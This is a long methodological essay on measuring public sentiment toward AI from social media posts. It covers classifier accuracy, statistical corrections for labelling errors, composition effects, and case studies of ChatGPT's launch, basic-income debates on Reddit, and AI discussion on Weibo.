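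Comparing each account with itself matters because different people comment on different things. Across all accounts that judged either group of aspects, the average shares were 74.6% and 47.7%, a gap of 27 points, but some of that gap came from differences between the people who judged each group. In a stricter comparison, the researchers used only posts that judged both groups for the same target. The gap was 15.5 points, but only 14 accounts had written such posts and ten of them showed no difference, so the whole result comes from four accounts.

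The finding suggests that a mathematician can think a system is useful and still object to how its maker presents the results. A tracker with one label per post would probably record this as a mixed or negative opinion of AI. After OpenAI released a set of mathematical results on 6 October, some posts looked forward to applications, while others criticised the company for promoting the number of results and disclosing little about its methods. It is unclear whether the release made people more critical of the reporting. Critical posts rose by an estimated 13 points when comparing the seven days before and after the release, but fell by 3 points when comparing five days on each side.

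The individual labels were also unstable. The researchers ran the extraction three times on 180 posts, without the final check. Any two runs agreed on whether a post was about AI and mathematics for 88% to 92% of posts, but produced the same full set of labels for only 39% to 47%. Putting the repeat labels for those posts into the main data gave gaps of 21.5 and 23.7 points, so the main result does not seem to depend on which run was used, although this test changed only a small part of the data.

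Agreement between runs does not show that the labels are right, since a model that misses a certain kind of irony will probably miss it every time. The researchers checked that the overall findings were plausible but had no independent human labels to measure accuracy against. The interval of 3.8 to 35.1 points reflects only the uncertainty from having so few accounts, and is calculated as if every label were correct. An OpenAI model also judged posts that criticised OpenAI, which may have affected the results. A few hundred posts labelled by mathematicians would help settle these doubts.

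### Can current models read stance?

Tests from 2026 show large differences between types of classifier. Oded had one person label 1,057 comments on the war, then tested several methods against those labels. Models based on word frequency scored an F1 of 0.46 at best. Unlike word lists, these models learn from labelled examples how much each word should count. DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, scored 0.80 after fine-tuning. GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model from 2024, scored between 0.81 and 0.88 depending on the prompt. It also produced the labels used to train DistilBERT, so DistilBERT learned partly from GPT-4o mini's mistakes.

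Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues (2026), in *StanceEval 2026*, ran a competition with the harder task of labelling Arabic tweets about subjects missing from the training data. The training tweets covered COVID-19 vaccines and digital transformation, plus women's empowerment for one of the two tests. The first test used tweets about women driving, and the second used tweets about electric cars and a three-term school year.

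| Test | Word-count models | Fine-tuned models | Prompted language models | Best competition entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza war, Reddit (Oded) | 0.36–0.46 | 0.80 | 0.81–0.88 | not applicable |
| Women driving, X (Albalawi and colleagues) | not tested | 0.56–0.66 | 0.67–0.74 | 0.90 |
| Electric cars and school terms, X (Albalawi and colleagues) | not tested | 0.54–0.72 | 0.66–0.75 | 0.94 |

All these numbers are F1 scores, but the competition's scores average only the "favour" and "against" labels, while Oded's also include "undefined". The prompted models in the competition were older open models given a simple instruction, and the best entries scored higher. Competitors used methods such as fine-tuned language models, prompts with retrieved examples, and combinations of several systems.

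Averaging scores for only "favour" and "against" hides poor performance on the third label, "none". On tweets about women driving, the winning entry averaged 0.90 over the first two labels but only 0.66 over all three, which implies an F1 of about 0.20 for "none". That figure is rough because only about 34 tweets belonged in the category, and the winner of the other test scored about 0.76 on "none". The label matters after an AI incident because many posts may mourn a victim or pass on news, and those posts belong in "none".

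### Can they recognise sarcasm?

Word lists ignore context, so they handle sarcasm poorly, and their errors may not cancel out over many texts. *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026) used a keyword list and a language model to measure how certain the writers of the same set of texts sounded, and found systematic errors in the keyword list's results.

Fine-tuned models also misread some kinds of text. *The Dark Side of AI Transformers* (2026) tested BERT and three related models on customer-service text. The models gave too much weight to offensive language, missed polite complaints, and misclassified many neutral texts. DistilBERT's F1 score was comparable to that of the VADER word list. A model with these weaknesses might miss a chatbot user's complaint if it is worded politely, such as "I was rather surprised to find my files gone."

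Current language models do much better, provided the analyst chooses a good one. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, Haman (2026) tested 59 inexpensive models in September 2025 on 1,000 invented posts about academic research. Half of the posts were evenly divided among five categories. On average, the models identified 52% of the sarcastic critiques in this half, but 93% to 96% of the posts in each of the other four categories, which included genuine praise and genuine criticism. The other half were all sarcastic posts that GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the early ChatGPT, had misread. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified all of them, while Llama 3.2 3B, small enough to run on an ordinary computer, identified 4%.

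One sarcastic post praised a study's robustness because its result held "provided participant 12 remains in the sample". Only 12 of the 59 models labelled it correctly. To get the joke, a reader has to know that a result isn't robust if it depends on one participant. Sarcasm about AI incidents often depends on similar background knowledge.

The best models' near-perfect scores probably overstate their accuracy on real posts. Language models wrote the test posts, and Haman kept only those that three leading models labeled the same way, which excluded any post they disagreed on. Two of those three models had also written the posts. Haman checked every label, but the test still provides little evidence about how well models classify real posts whose meaning is unclear.

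Large models don't always perform better. *Small Wins Big* (2026) compared four open language models with small models trained for the task, using sarcastic text that mixed Hindi and English, and found that the small models did better. The large models received only a short instruction and no examples. An analyst with a few thousand labelled posts in an unusual dialect may still get better results by training a small model.

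### Agreeing with people who disagree

These scores measure agreement with labels that someone chose, so an imperfect score does not always mean the model was wrong. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated classification tasks from 14 political science studies. The three authors and 13 language models labelled the same 100 texts from each study, following the same written rules.

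In the seven tasks where people agreed more with each other, their average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61. Their agreement with the models ranged from 0.47 to 0.64, excluding one older model that did worse. In the other seven tasks, people's agreement with each other was 0.28, and their agreement with the same models ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. The three people agreed no more often than chance would predict on whether a text contained emotive rhetoric, which is worrying for anyone who uses human labels of tone as a standard.

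People and models had trouble with the same texts. In the tasks with higher agreement, a model matched a given person 89% of the time when the other two people agreed, but 66% of the time when they disagreed. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found a similar result with 200 texts rated for stance. The ratings of two people had an average correlation of 0.77, and those of two language models 0.79.

Current models are not always as good as people. In the data-centre study, the two human coders had a kappa of 0.786 with each other, while DeepSeek v3.1 averaged 0.656 with them. That model dates from 2025, and the task involved the kinds of news posts and indirect objections that follow an AI incident. Nakamura and colleagues also coded without training or discussion, so a well-trained team would probably have agreed more and been harder to match.

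Clearer labelling instructions can help more than a better model. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one task, sharpening the definitions and adding guidance for mixed cases. Human agreement rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved too, although two small ones got worse. Someone studying a robotaxi crash should decide before labelling whether a shared headline counts as a stance and whether anger at the safety operator counts against the company.

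### Why an old score doesn't carry over

Published accuracy figures often come from tests on product reviews or general collections of tweets. Stance is unusually easy to classify in reviews because each one has an obvious target, so "terrible" in a review of ChatGPT probably refers to ChatGPT. In a post about a crash, it might refer to the car, the driver, the road, the news coverage or the deaths.

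Some accuracy figures measure how well a classifier imitates another program, not how well it reads reviews. Alhusseini and Feizi-Derakhshi (2025), in *Benchmarking ChatGPT and DeepSeek in April 2025*, report 96.41% accuracy for a neural network that labelled reviews of the two apps, but they scored it against labels from TextBlob, a program that relies on a word list. TextBlob had labelled 7.2% of ChatGPT's reviews and 8.0% of DeepSeek's as negative, although DeepSeek's average rating was lower (3.45 stars against 3.75) and many of its reviewers had given it one star.

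The test was also too easy. TextBlob had labelled only about 305 of the roughly 4,000 reviews negative, and the researchers copied reviews from the smaller categories until all three were the same size. They then set aside a fifth of the enlarged collection for testing, including 567 negative reviews. Many of these must have been copies of each other, and most almost certainly also appeared in the training data.

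Even a well-designed test may not show how well a classifier will handle a new incident. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (2026) distinguishes tests that use the same targets as the training data from tests on unseen targets, and a new incident is nearly always an unseen target. Having similar subjects in the training data does not reliably make a target easier to classify. Albalawi and colleagues expected tweets about women driving to be easier than those about electric cars and school terms, because some of the training tweets concerned women's empowerment, but the competitors' classifiers did worse on them. The researchers suggest that people discussed women driving with more sarcasm and conditional support, while most tweets about the school terms plainly opposed them, but they could not test these explanations.

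New incidents also change what words mean. Before October 2025, "Gorgeous door handles" under a picture of a Xiaomi SU7 was probably a compliment. After bystanders in Chengdu could not open the doors of a burning car, the same words could be an accusation. Even a classifier that passed every test on posts from the Anhui crash in March could not recognize the new meaning. A language model trained before October couldn't either, unless the analyst explained the event in the prompt.

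The safest approach is to label a random sample of posts from the incident itself and score the classifier on those, separately for each target. Nakamura and colleagues suggest running several language models on further posts and having people review the ones on which the models disagree, since these are most likely to expose gaps in the rules. The analyst should measure accuracy on the random sample, because the disputed posts are harder than average. If the story changes, as it did when attention moved from driver assistance to door handles, the analyst needs a new sample.

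## How far do classification errors distort the totals?

The total number of negative posts is right only if the classifier wrongly includes as many posts as it wrongly leaves out. Collecting more posts doesn't make these errors equal, though O'Connor and colleagues hoped that a word list's mistakes would cancel out over many messages.

Suppose people post 10,000 times about a robotaxi company in a quiet week, and 2,000 of the posts are negative. The classifier correctly labels 70% of the negative posts, which is 1,400. It also wrongly labels 20% of the other 8,000 as negative, which adds 1,600. The tracker then shows 3,000 negative posts, or 30%, when the true share is 20%, and collecting more posts would not reduce that error.

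In general, let p be the true negative share, s the chance that the classifier catches a negative post (its recall), and c the chance that it correctly leaves out any other post. The observed negative share, q, is the sum of the posts it catches and the posts it wrongly adds:

q = s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p).

Suppose a crash turns people against the company and the true share doubles from 20% to 40%. With s at 0.70 and c at 0.80, q is 0.28 + 0.12 = 0.40. This time the total is correct, because the classifier misses 1,200 negative posts and wrongly adds 1,200 others. But the chart shows a rise from 30% to 40%, half the real increase. As long as s and c stay the same, the classifier multiplies every change by s + c − 1, which is 0.50 here.

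The error rates may change, however. Suppose opinion stays the same after the crash, but many people write sad posts about the victims. The classifier is more likely to label these posts negative, so c falls to 0.70. The observed share is then 0.14 + 0.24 = 0.38. The tracker shows an eight-point rise even though opposition hasn't changed, which is close to the ten-point rise it shows when opposition doubles.

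### Accuracy says little about the total

A classifier can be highly accurate and still produce a badly wrong total. In *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, Jerzak, King and Strezhnev (2022) point out that a rule predicting "war never occurs" is right for more than 99% of pairs of countries in a given year, yet puts the number of wars at zero. They also note that a classifier that gets 60% of documents right can misstate a category's share by as much as 40 percentage points. The Apollo Go classifier was 59% accurate, so its error could have been about that large. That would require nearly all the mistakes to go in one direction, and nobody can tell how close it came without a breakdown of the mistakes.

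In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) compared a language model's labels with labels people had already given the same texts. On misinformation, the model labelled 77.6% of texts correctly and its total was 9 points off. On toxic language, it labelled 56.6% correctly and was off by 35 points. Some earlier researchers had suggested that 70% accuracy might be enough for analysing totals when little is at stake.

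False alarms distort the totals for rare categories most, for the same reason that a bot detector overcounts bots when most accounts are real. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) finds the same pattern in platforms' estimates of how much content breaks their rules.

### Working back to the true share

An analyst who knows s and c can solve the formula for p:

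p = (q + c − 1) ÷ (s + c − 1).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. In the quiet week it correctly gives (0.30 − 0.20) ÷ 0.50 = 0.20. It fails if the analyst measures s and c in the quiet week and keeps using them after the crash.

| Week | True negative share | Actual c | Tracker shows | Corrected with quiet-week s and c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet week | 20% | 0.80 | 30% | 20% |
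| Opposition doubles | 40% | 0.80 | 40% | 40% |
| Only the errors change | 20% | 0.70 | 38% | 36% |

The correction divides by s + c − 1, which restores real changes to their full size but enlarges false ones by the same factor. In the last row, it turns a false rise of 8 points into one of 16.

The same thing can happen when an analyst compares two groups in one week. If 20% of posts by both men and women are negative, but c is 0.80 for men and 0.70 for women, women's posts will appear more negative, and applying the men's error rates to both groups will double the apparent gap. Validation posts therefore have to come from the same event, period and group as the posts being counted. If the analyst weights posts by views, the validation posts must be weighted the same way, since the classifier may do worse on widely seen posts.

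*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly reused error rates can mislead. The study used language models to grade two other models' answers to exam questions, which is a different task from classifying Weibo posts, but the same algebra applies. On biology, one grader had an s + c − 1 of 0.38 for the first model's answers and 0.09 for the second's, so it could barely tell the second model's right answers from its wrong ones. In the biology tests, reusing one set of error rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was better.

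Precision carries over from one sample to another even less well than s and c do. In the quiet week, 1,400 of the 3,000 posts labelled negative are actually negative, a precision of 0.47. When opposition doubles, precision rises to 0.70 although the classifier has not improved. Readers can't correct a study's totals from precision alone, which is all that Gao and colleagues reported for their pandemic tracker.

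### Three labels

With positive, neutral and negative labels, the analyst needs a confusion matrix, a table showing how the classifier labels posts of each true class. This is an invented one for a classifier that often takes sarcasm for praise:

| True class | Labelled positive | Labelled neutral | Labelled negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Neutral | 10% | 80% | 10% |
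| Negative | 20% | 20% | 60% |

Suppose that in a quiet week 30% of posts are positive, 50% neutral and 20% negative, and the classifier's totals match these shares exactly because its many mistakes happen to balance. After a crash, the true shares become 20%, 40% and 40%, but the classifier reports 26%, 44% and 30%. True net sentiment falls 30 points, from +10 to −20, while the chart shows a fall of 14, from +10 to −4. An analyst who had checked the totals in the quiet week would have found no error, and would then have missed more than half the fall.

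To correct the totals, the analyst solves three simultaneous equations to find the true shares that would produce the observed ones, given the matrix. If the classifier labels posts from two classes, say neutral and negative, in nearly the same proportions, small errors in the matrix can make the estimated shares badly wrong or even negative. With three classes, the analyst also has to estimate six error rates instead of two, usually from the same small sample.

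### What 200 validation posts can tell you

Suppose people label 200 random posts from the week when opposition doubled, and 80 turn out to be negative. The estimate of s is based on those 80 posts and has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points. The estimate of c is based on the other 120 and has a margin of about 7 points. Together they give the top line of the formula a margin of about 6 points. Dividing by 0.50 doubles that margin, so the corrected share is 40%, give or take 12 points.

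The analyst could have got a better estimate from the 200 validation posts alone. If 80 of 200 random posts are negative, the share is 40%, give or take 7 points. The formula does not use this information, because it takes only the error rates from the 200 posts. The formula is more useful when the validation posts are not a random sample, for example because the analyst chose 100 negative posts and 100 others.

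A margin of 7 points is still wide for a tracker. With 200 human labels in each of two weeks, the change from 20% to 40% would have a margin of about 9 points, which is small enough to detect a doubling but too large to confirm a rise of 8 points. If the analyst splits each week's sample evenly between men and women, the margin for each group grows by about 40%.

### Estimating shares without labelling each post

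Some methods combine a small set of human labels with a large collection of unlabelled posts more efficiently. One of the older ones doesn't classify individual posts. Hopkins and King (2010) proposed it in *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science* because social scientists usually need only the share of documents in each category.

The idea works even with a single word. Suppose that in a hand-labelled sample, 30% of posts criticising a carmaker contain the word "barrier", and 5% of other posts do. If 15% of all later posts contain it, the share of those posts that are critical is (15 − 5) ÷ (30 − 5), or 40%. This is the misclassification formula with a word in place of the classifier. The full method records which of about 16 word stems each post contains. With 16 stems, there are 65,536 possible patterns. The method finds the category shares that best fit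 how often each pattern appears, then repeats this with other random sets of stems and averages the results.

The method allows the shares to change after the hand-labelling, so in principle an analyst could label posts once and track the following weeks. But it assumes that people within each category keep using words the same way, and an AI incident can easily break that assumption. Suppose news reports about the concrete barrier lead 15% of the non-critical posts to mention it, up from 5%. Then 21% of all posts would mention it, and the estimated critical share would rise from 40% to 64% with no change in opinion.

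Jerzak and colleagues tried to reduce this problem with a version that represents words as numbers, chooses combinations of those numbers that separate the categories well, and discards labelled documents that don't resemble the new ones. They tested it on 73 collections, 69 from social media, usually by labelling 300 documents and estimating each category's share of the next 300. The total error across all categories was on average 8.6 points smaller than with the original method, a 34% reduction, which implies that roughly 16 points of error remained. The new method also beat the best conventional classifier on 98.6% of the collections, but the comparison predates today's language models.

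### Correcting the machine's average

Prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, keeps the classifier and uses human labels to measure its average error. For a share, the basic estimator is:

estimate = machine average over all posts + average of (human label − machine label) in a random sample.

Each label is 1 for negative and 0 for anything else. The method assumes that the human labels are right and that the hand-labelled posts are a random sample of the posts being measured. It assumes nothing about how the classifier works or what kind of mistakes it makes.

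In the week when only the errors changed, the analyst has 100,000 posts, of which 20% are truly negative, but the classifier labels 38% negative. People label a random sample of 200 posts and find 44 negative, or 22%. The classifier labels 80 of the same 200 negative, or 40%, including 31 of the 44. The classifier's share of the sample is 18 points higher than the human share, so the analyst subtracts 18 points from 38% and estimates that 20% of all the posts are negative.

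This differs from the human figure of 22% because the sample happened to include slightly too many posts that the classifier labels negative. The basic estimator adjusts fully for that imbalance, which is too much when the classifier is poor. *PPI++* (2023) therefore adds a weight:

estimate = human share in the sample + λ × (machine share overall − machine share in the sample).

If λ is 1, this is the basic estimator, and if λ is 0, it does not use the classifier. The method sets λ from the data. The better the classifier's labels track the human ones, the more weight they get. Here λ is about 0.28, so the estimate is 22 − 0.28 × 2, or about 21%.

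| Method | Estimated negative share | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine labels alone | 38% | ±0.3 |
| Solving the formula with the new s and c | 17% | ±17 |
| Human labels alone | 22% | ±6 |
| Basic estimator | 20% | ±7 |
| Tuned estimator | 21% | ±5 |

The machine labels give the only clearly wrong estimate, although their margin of error is by far the narrowest. That margin, 0.3 points, covers chance variation in which posts were collected but not the classifier's errors. The basic estimator matches the true figure here by chance. Over many samples it would be slightly less precise than the human labels alone, and even the tuned version gains less than half a point of precision from the other 99,800 posts.

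### Design-based supervised learning

Egami and colleagues' method, design-based supervised learning, applies a similar correction to each post. It first trains a small model to predict the human label from the machine label and other useful information, such as the post's length or the type of account. This prediction is each post's provisional value. For each hand-labelled post, the method then adds the difference between the human label and the prediction, divided by the post's chance of being selected for labelling. If people label 200 of 100,000 posts, that chance is 1 in 500, so each difference is multiplied by 500 because each labelled post represents 500 posts.

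Posts need not all have the same chance of being selected for hand-labeling. An analyst could label one in 100 posts under a hashtag full of sarcasm and one in 1,000 elsewhere, and dividing by each post's chance of selection would correct for the difference. But the analyst must know every post's chance, and none can be zero. If nobody ever checks the posts on which the classifier seems confident, the method can't correct the classifier's mistakes on those posts.

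The corrected values can also be used in a regression, for instance to test whether posts became more negative after a crash, controlling for account type. Like prediction-powered inference, the method requires a sample from the posts being analysed, so labels from March can't correct a total for October. Free packages, dsl and ppi_py, exist for the two methods, and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) includes worked notebooks for both.

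### How much do the corrections gain?

Correcting a model's labels with a sample of human labels is good at removing bias, but it often adds little precision over using the human labels alone. In Egami and colleagues' misinformation test, 100 human labels were enough to remove the 9-point bias. The typical error after correction was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 points for the same 100 labels alone. In the toxic language test, where the model was much less accurate, correction reduced the typical error from 5.0 to 4.9 points.

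*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb. When machine labels are plentiful, the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction of roughly R², the squared correlation between machine and human labels. To estimate a share of 40% to within 3 points from human labels alone, an analyst would need about 1,025 of them. With s at 0.70 and c at 0.80, R² is 0.25, and the tuned estimator would need about 770. If both rates were 0.90, R² would be 0.63, and the estimator would still need about 380.

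Very small samples can make the tuned estimator worse than human labels alone, because the analyst has to estimate λ from the same few posts. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calculates that, for data that follow a bell curve, the tuned estimator does better only if the correlation between machine and human labels exceeds about 0.24 with 20 human labels, or 0.07 with 200. The thresholds are different for yes-or-no labels, but the pattern is similar. Choosing λ and calculating the margin of error from the same posts also tends to make the margin too narrow.

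*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on regressions using four datasets, one of them about sentiment. On average, both methods came closer to the result from labelling everything by hand than human labels alone did. Design-based supervised learning did best on average, but on one dataset it did worse than human labels alone, and the researchers could not find out why. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 human labels.

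The results for solving the misclassification formula are discouraging. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) used language models to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred, with human verdicts on about one comparison in ten. The formula's intervals for the share preferring one chatbot were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, close to the full range from 0% to 100%. The tuned estimator's intervals were 27 to 30 points wide.

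More cautious estimates also make it easier to miss a real change. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, mostly about differences between groups. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. Corrections brought false findings down to the expected rate, but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes. Correcting the totals will still reduce false reports of backlash, but analysts will also miss some real backlashes unless people label more posts.

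The same study found that a researcher could produce a "significant" result for 94% of the hypotheses where no real effect existed by trying different models and rewording the prompt. Correcting the results with a random human-labelled sample limits this, because it adjusts the results of different prompts towards the same human labels.

### What no correction repairs

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. If coders correctly label 90% of the posts an expert would call negative and 90% of the rest, the formula applies to their errors too, and a real rise of 20 points will appear as 16 even if the analyst corrects the machine's errors perfectly. A majority vote helps only if coders make different mistakes, but they tend to mislabel the same ambiguous posts.

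Chew and Williams (2026) simulated this problem in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*. When they corrected machine labels with the majority vote of two imperfect coders, the estimated overall share was less than one percentage point off on average, but the 95% intervals contained the true share only 43% to 82% of the time. Estimated relationships between the label and other variables were much too weak. Chew and Williams propose having an expert label a random subset of the hand-labelled posts, including some on which the coders agree, and using those labels to correct for the coders' errors. This still depends on the expert being right.

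Correcting for classification errors also cannot fix a poor choice of what to measure. If the coding rules count grief for crash victims as negative, the corrected total will still include that grief.

The random sample also comes only from posts the analyst collected, so it can't correct for missing or paid posts. It can't show whether opinions changed or different people started posting, or how well the platform's users represent the wider public.

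## Did people change their minds, or did different people start posting?

Suppose two kinds of people post about a chatbot. Enthusiasts are negative in 20% of their posts and sceptics in 60%. At first sceptics write 10% of the posts, so the overall negative share is 0.90 × 20% + 0.10 × 60% = 24%. Then a scandal brings in more sceptics until they write half the posts, and the negative share becomes 0.50 × 20% + 0.50 × 60% = 40%. The negative share has risen by 16 percentage points even though neither group thinks worse of the chatbot.

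This is a composition effect, and it would appear even if the analyst had collected every post and labelled each one correctly. The total would rise just as much without any new people if the original sceptics posted nine times as often and the enthusiasts kept posting at their usual rate.

### Splitting a change in two

Often both things happen at once. Suppose the enthusiasts also sour on the chatbot, from 20% negative to 30%. The total then ends at 45%, a rise of 21 points, which an analyst can split into two parts:

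change in total = sum of (average share of posts × change in negative rate) + sum of (average negative rate × change in share of posts).

Each sum runs over the groups, and each average is the mean of the before and after figures. The enthusiasts' share of posts averages 70% and their negative rate rose by 10 points, which adds 7 points. The sceptics' rate didn't change, so changes within groups account for 7 points in total. The enthusiasts' share fell by 40 points and their negative rate averages 25%, which subtracts 10 points. The sceptics' share rose by 40 points and their rate was 60%, which adds 24. Changes in the groups' shares therefore account for the other 14 points. Using average shares is a compromise, since the first part would be 9 points with the starting shares and 5 with the final ones.

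The answer also depends on how the analyst defines the groups. If the analyst calls people sceptics because of what they posted that week, anyone who changes their mind moves to the other group, and the formula counts a real change of opinion as a change in composition. Groups based on something the event can't alter, such as occupation or the year an account was opened, are safer. Very broad groups cause the opposite error. If "artists" includes both photographers and illustrators, and many angry illustrators start posting, artists as a group become more negative although no artist has changed their mind. Putting people in the wrong groups has a similar effect, because it makes the groups look more alike than they are.

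### The launch of ChatGPT

*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known claim of a composition effect in reactions to AI. It uses 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT, posted by 1.6 million users from the chatbot's launch on 30 November 2022 to 1 February 2023. After several ready-made sentiment classifiers had done badly, the researchers used GPT-4o mini to label each tweet's stance toward ChatGPT and its impact as positive, neutral or negative. The model's labels matched one researcher's on 87% of 500 tweets, with similar F1 scores for all three labels. About 51% of tweets were neutral, 31% positive and 18% negative.

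The same model inferred each user's country from the location field in their profile and their occupation from the profile's description. The researchers then used O*NET, a US database of occupations, to find the level of writing, programming and mathematics that each job requires. To measure culture, they used each country's scores in Geert Hofstede's framework for individualism, uncertainty avoidance (discomfort with ambiguity) and power distance (acceptance of unequal power). Many profiles were blank or contained jokes, so the main analysis of who joined when covers 312,858 users, about a fifth of the total, in 117 countries.

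Statisticians, information security analysts and programmers were among the first to tweet about ChatGPT, while writers and editors generally started later. Each extra point of programming skill on O*NET's scale was associated with about a 10% higher rate of joining the discussion, and each extra point of writing skill with about a 3% lower rate. Users in jobs that require more writing were less likely to post positive tweets, though no more likely to post negative ones. Those in more mathematical jobs were more positive and less negative.

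Rauchfleisch and colleagues averaged the sentiment of each user's tweets on a scale from −1 to +1. The average was about 0.001 lower for each day later that a user first tweeted, or roughly 0.06 lower over the nine weeks. That is equivalent to 6 points of net sentiment, about half the overall figure of about +12. They conclude that the discussion became more critical mainly because the people who joined later were more sceptical, and that the early users did not change their minds.

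The first half of that conclusion fits the evidence better than the second. A single average per user can't show whether the user's view changed. Suppose half the users join in December and half in January, and the December users post equally often in both months. In this invented example, net sentiment falls for two different reasons:

| What happens | December users in December | December users in January | December users' average | January users |
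|---|---|---|---|---|
| More sceptical people join | +20 | +20 | +20 | +10 |
| Everyone becomes less positive | +20 | +10 | +15 | +10 |

In both rows the later users have a lower average, so the regression would show the same pattern. Users in the study wrote only 2.4 tweets each on average, so many of them expressed a view only on the day they joined. Those who joined in January may have been more sceptical to begin with, or they may have been reacting to that month's news. Comparing the early users' December tweets with their January ones would help to distinguish these explanations.

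The results for occupations give some support to the idea that different people started posting, but less than the paper suggests. Only writing skill was linked to both joining later and being less positive. Programmers joined early but were no more positive than others with similar writing and mathematical skills. Mathematical skill had no clear link to when people joined.

One episode does look like a composition effect. On 10 December, a user tweeted about publishing a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools, which drew a wave of criticism from writers, editors, art directors and other creative workers. Some called the book a cash grab built on stolen art. Many of the critics may never have tweeted about ChatGPT otherwise, but the study doesn't show what, if anything, they thought of it a week earlier.

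### Individualist countries

Users in more individualist countries tended to join the discussion earlier, but they were also more critical. A 50-point difference on the 100-point individualism scale corresponded to about one-third higher odds that a tweet was negative rather than neutral. If users in those countries joined first, later arrivals from elsewhere should have made the discussion more positive, the opposite of the shift the researchers set out to explain. Users in countries with high uncertainty avoidance were slightly less likely to be positive, and power distance made no detectable difference.

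The link between individualism and joining early is also weak. Among the 30 countries with the most tweets, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and China were among the earliest to join, though none is usually considered individualist, and France was among the latest. Each user received their country's individualism score whatever their own values, and a check of 392 profiles confirmed the assigned country for only 83%. Individualist countries also tend to be richer, and the model did not adjust for wealth. So the results describe which countries' Twitter users were more critical, but are weak evidence that individualism was the reason. An earlier American survey found that more individualist people were more positive about AI. Both findings could be true, because one compares people within a country and the other compares countries.

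### Stances that did shift

Composition isn't always the main explanation. Kim, Veselovsky and Anderson (2023), in *Capturing Dynamics in Online Public Discourse*, applied a version of the decomposition to 1.22 million Reddit comments about universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. Average stance grew more negative from June 2016 to March 2019, then recovered almost completely by mid-2022.

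The researchers grouped users by the year of their first Reddit comment and rebuilt the curve of average stance in two ways. When they let each group's share of the comments vary but fixed its stance at its long-run average, the result differed from the real curve by about 0.05 points per quarter on a scale from −1 to +1. When they fixed the shares and let the stances vary, it differed by about 0.005. Newer users were more negative than long-time users, so the changing mix of users played some part, but most of the movement happened within the groups. Grouping the comments by topic gave a similar result, with a correlation of 0.98 between the real curve and the one based on changing stances, and 0.13 for the one based on changing topics.

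Even this doesn't prove that individuals changed their minds, because the people in a group who commented in 2016 may not be the ones who commented in 2019. Andrew Yang's presidential campaign, which centred on basic income, could have prompted supporters from every join-year group to start commenting, making each group more positive without anyone changing their mind. The topic result is weaker still, because the topic classifier had an F1 of only about 0.4. Errors like these blur the differences between topics, so the analysis understates how much of the shift in sentiment comes from changes in the mix of topics.

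### Changing the subject on Weibo

A change in the mix of topics can shift overall sentiment, just as a change in the mix of people can. Lai and colleagues at Peking University examined this using 595,403 Weibo posts from January 2023 to the start of September 2024. They wanted posts about AI's consequences for society, so they trained a classifier to remove product announcements, tutorials, marketing and similar posts. The classifier had a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.80.

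A DeepSeek language model then screened the 203,657 remaining posts and rejected about a quarter. It also assigned each post a main topic and a stance. Its stance labels matched human labels on 80% of 200 posts, and its main-topic labels matched on 88%.

Stance depended heavily on the topic. Of the posts about misinformation and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI), 83.0% were negative, compared with 67.6% for fairness and ethics and 63.8% for privacy. Posts about work and productivity, the largest topic, were mostly neutral. If 83% of deepfake posts and 30% of all other posts were negative, an increase in deepfake posts from 10% to 30% of the total would raise the overall negative share from 35% to 46%, even if stances on every topic stayed the same.

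Over the 20 months to August 2024, the share of the discussion about work and productivity fell by about 8 percentage points, while the share about education rose by almost 7 and the share about emotional interaction with AI rose by 4. To separate changes in stance from these shifts in topic, the researchers modelled each post's stance using its month, its main topic and the search term that found it. They then predicted the stance of posts in each month with the mix of topics and search terms held constant. The predicted negative share rose by 0.32 percentage points over the period, with a 95% interval from −1.82 to +2.47. The predicted positive share rose by 1.49 points, with an interval that also includes zero.

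That rules out a large, steady turn against AI within these topics, at least among the posts collected, but a modest one is still possible because the interval doesn't account for labelling errors. If those errors made the measured change a third smaller than the real one, the upper end would be nearer 4 points. The researchers had only nicknames, not stable account identifiers, so they couldn't follow individual users. Some people may have become more critical while others became less so, or new critics may have replaced old ones.

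### The deepfake surge of August 2024

At the end of August 2024, the collection filled with posts about deepfakes. Lai and colleagues don't name the cause, but the timing fits a scandal in South Korea, where journalists and police had begun to uncover chat rooms in which men shared fake sexual images of women they knew. South Korean women appealed for help on Weibo, where users shared their posts nearly 150,000 times in two days, according to KrASIA's *My life is not your porn*. By 1 September, Global Times' *Deepfake crime in S.Korea triggers discussions in China* (2024) was reporting on the attention the case had received in China.

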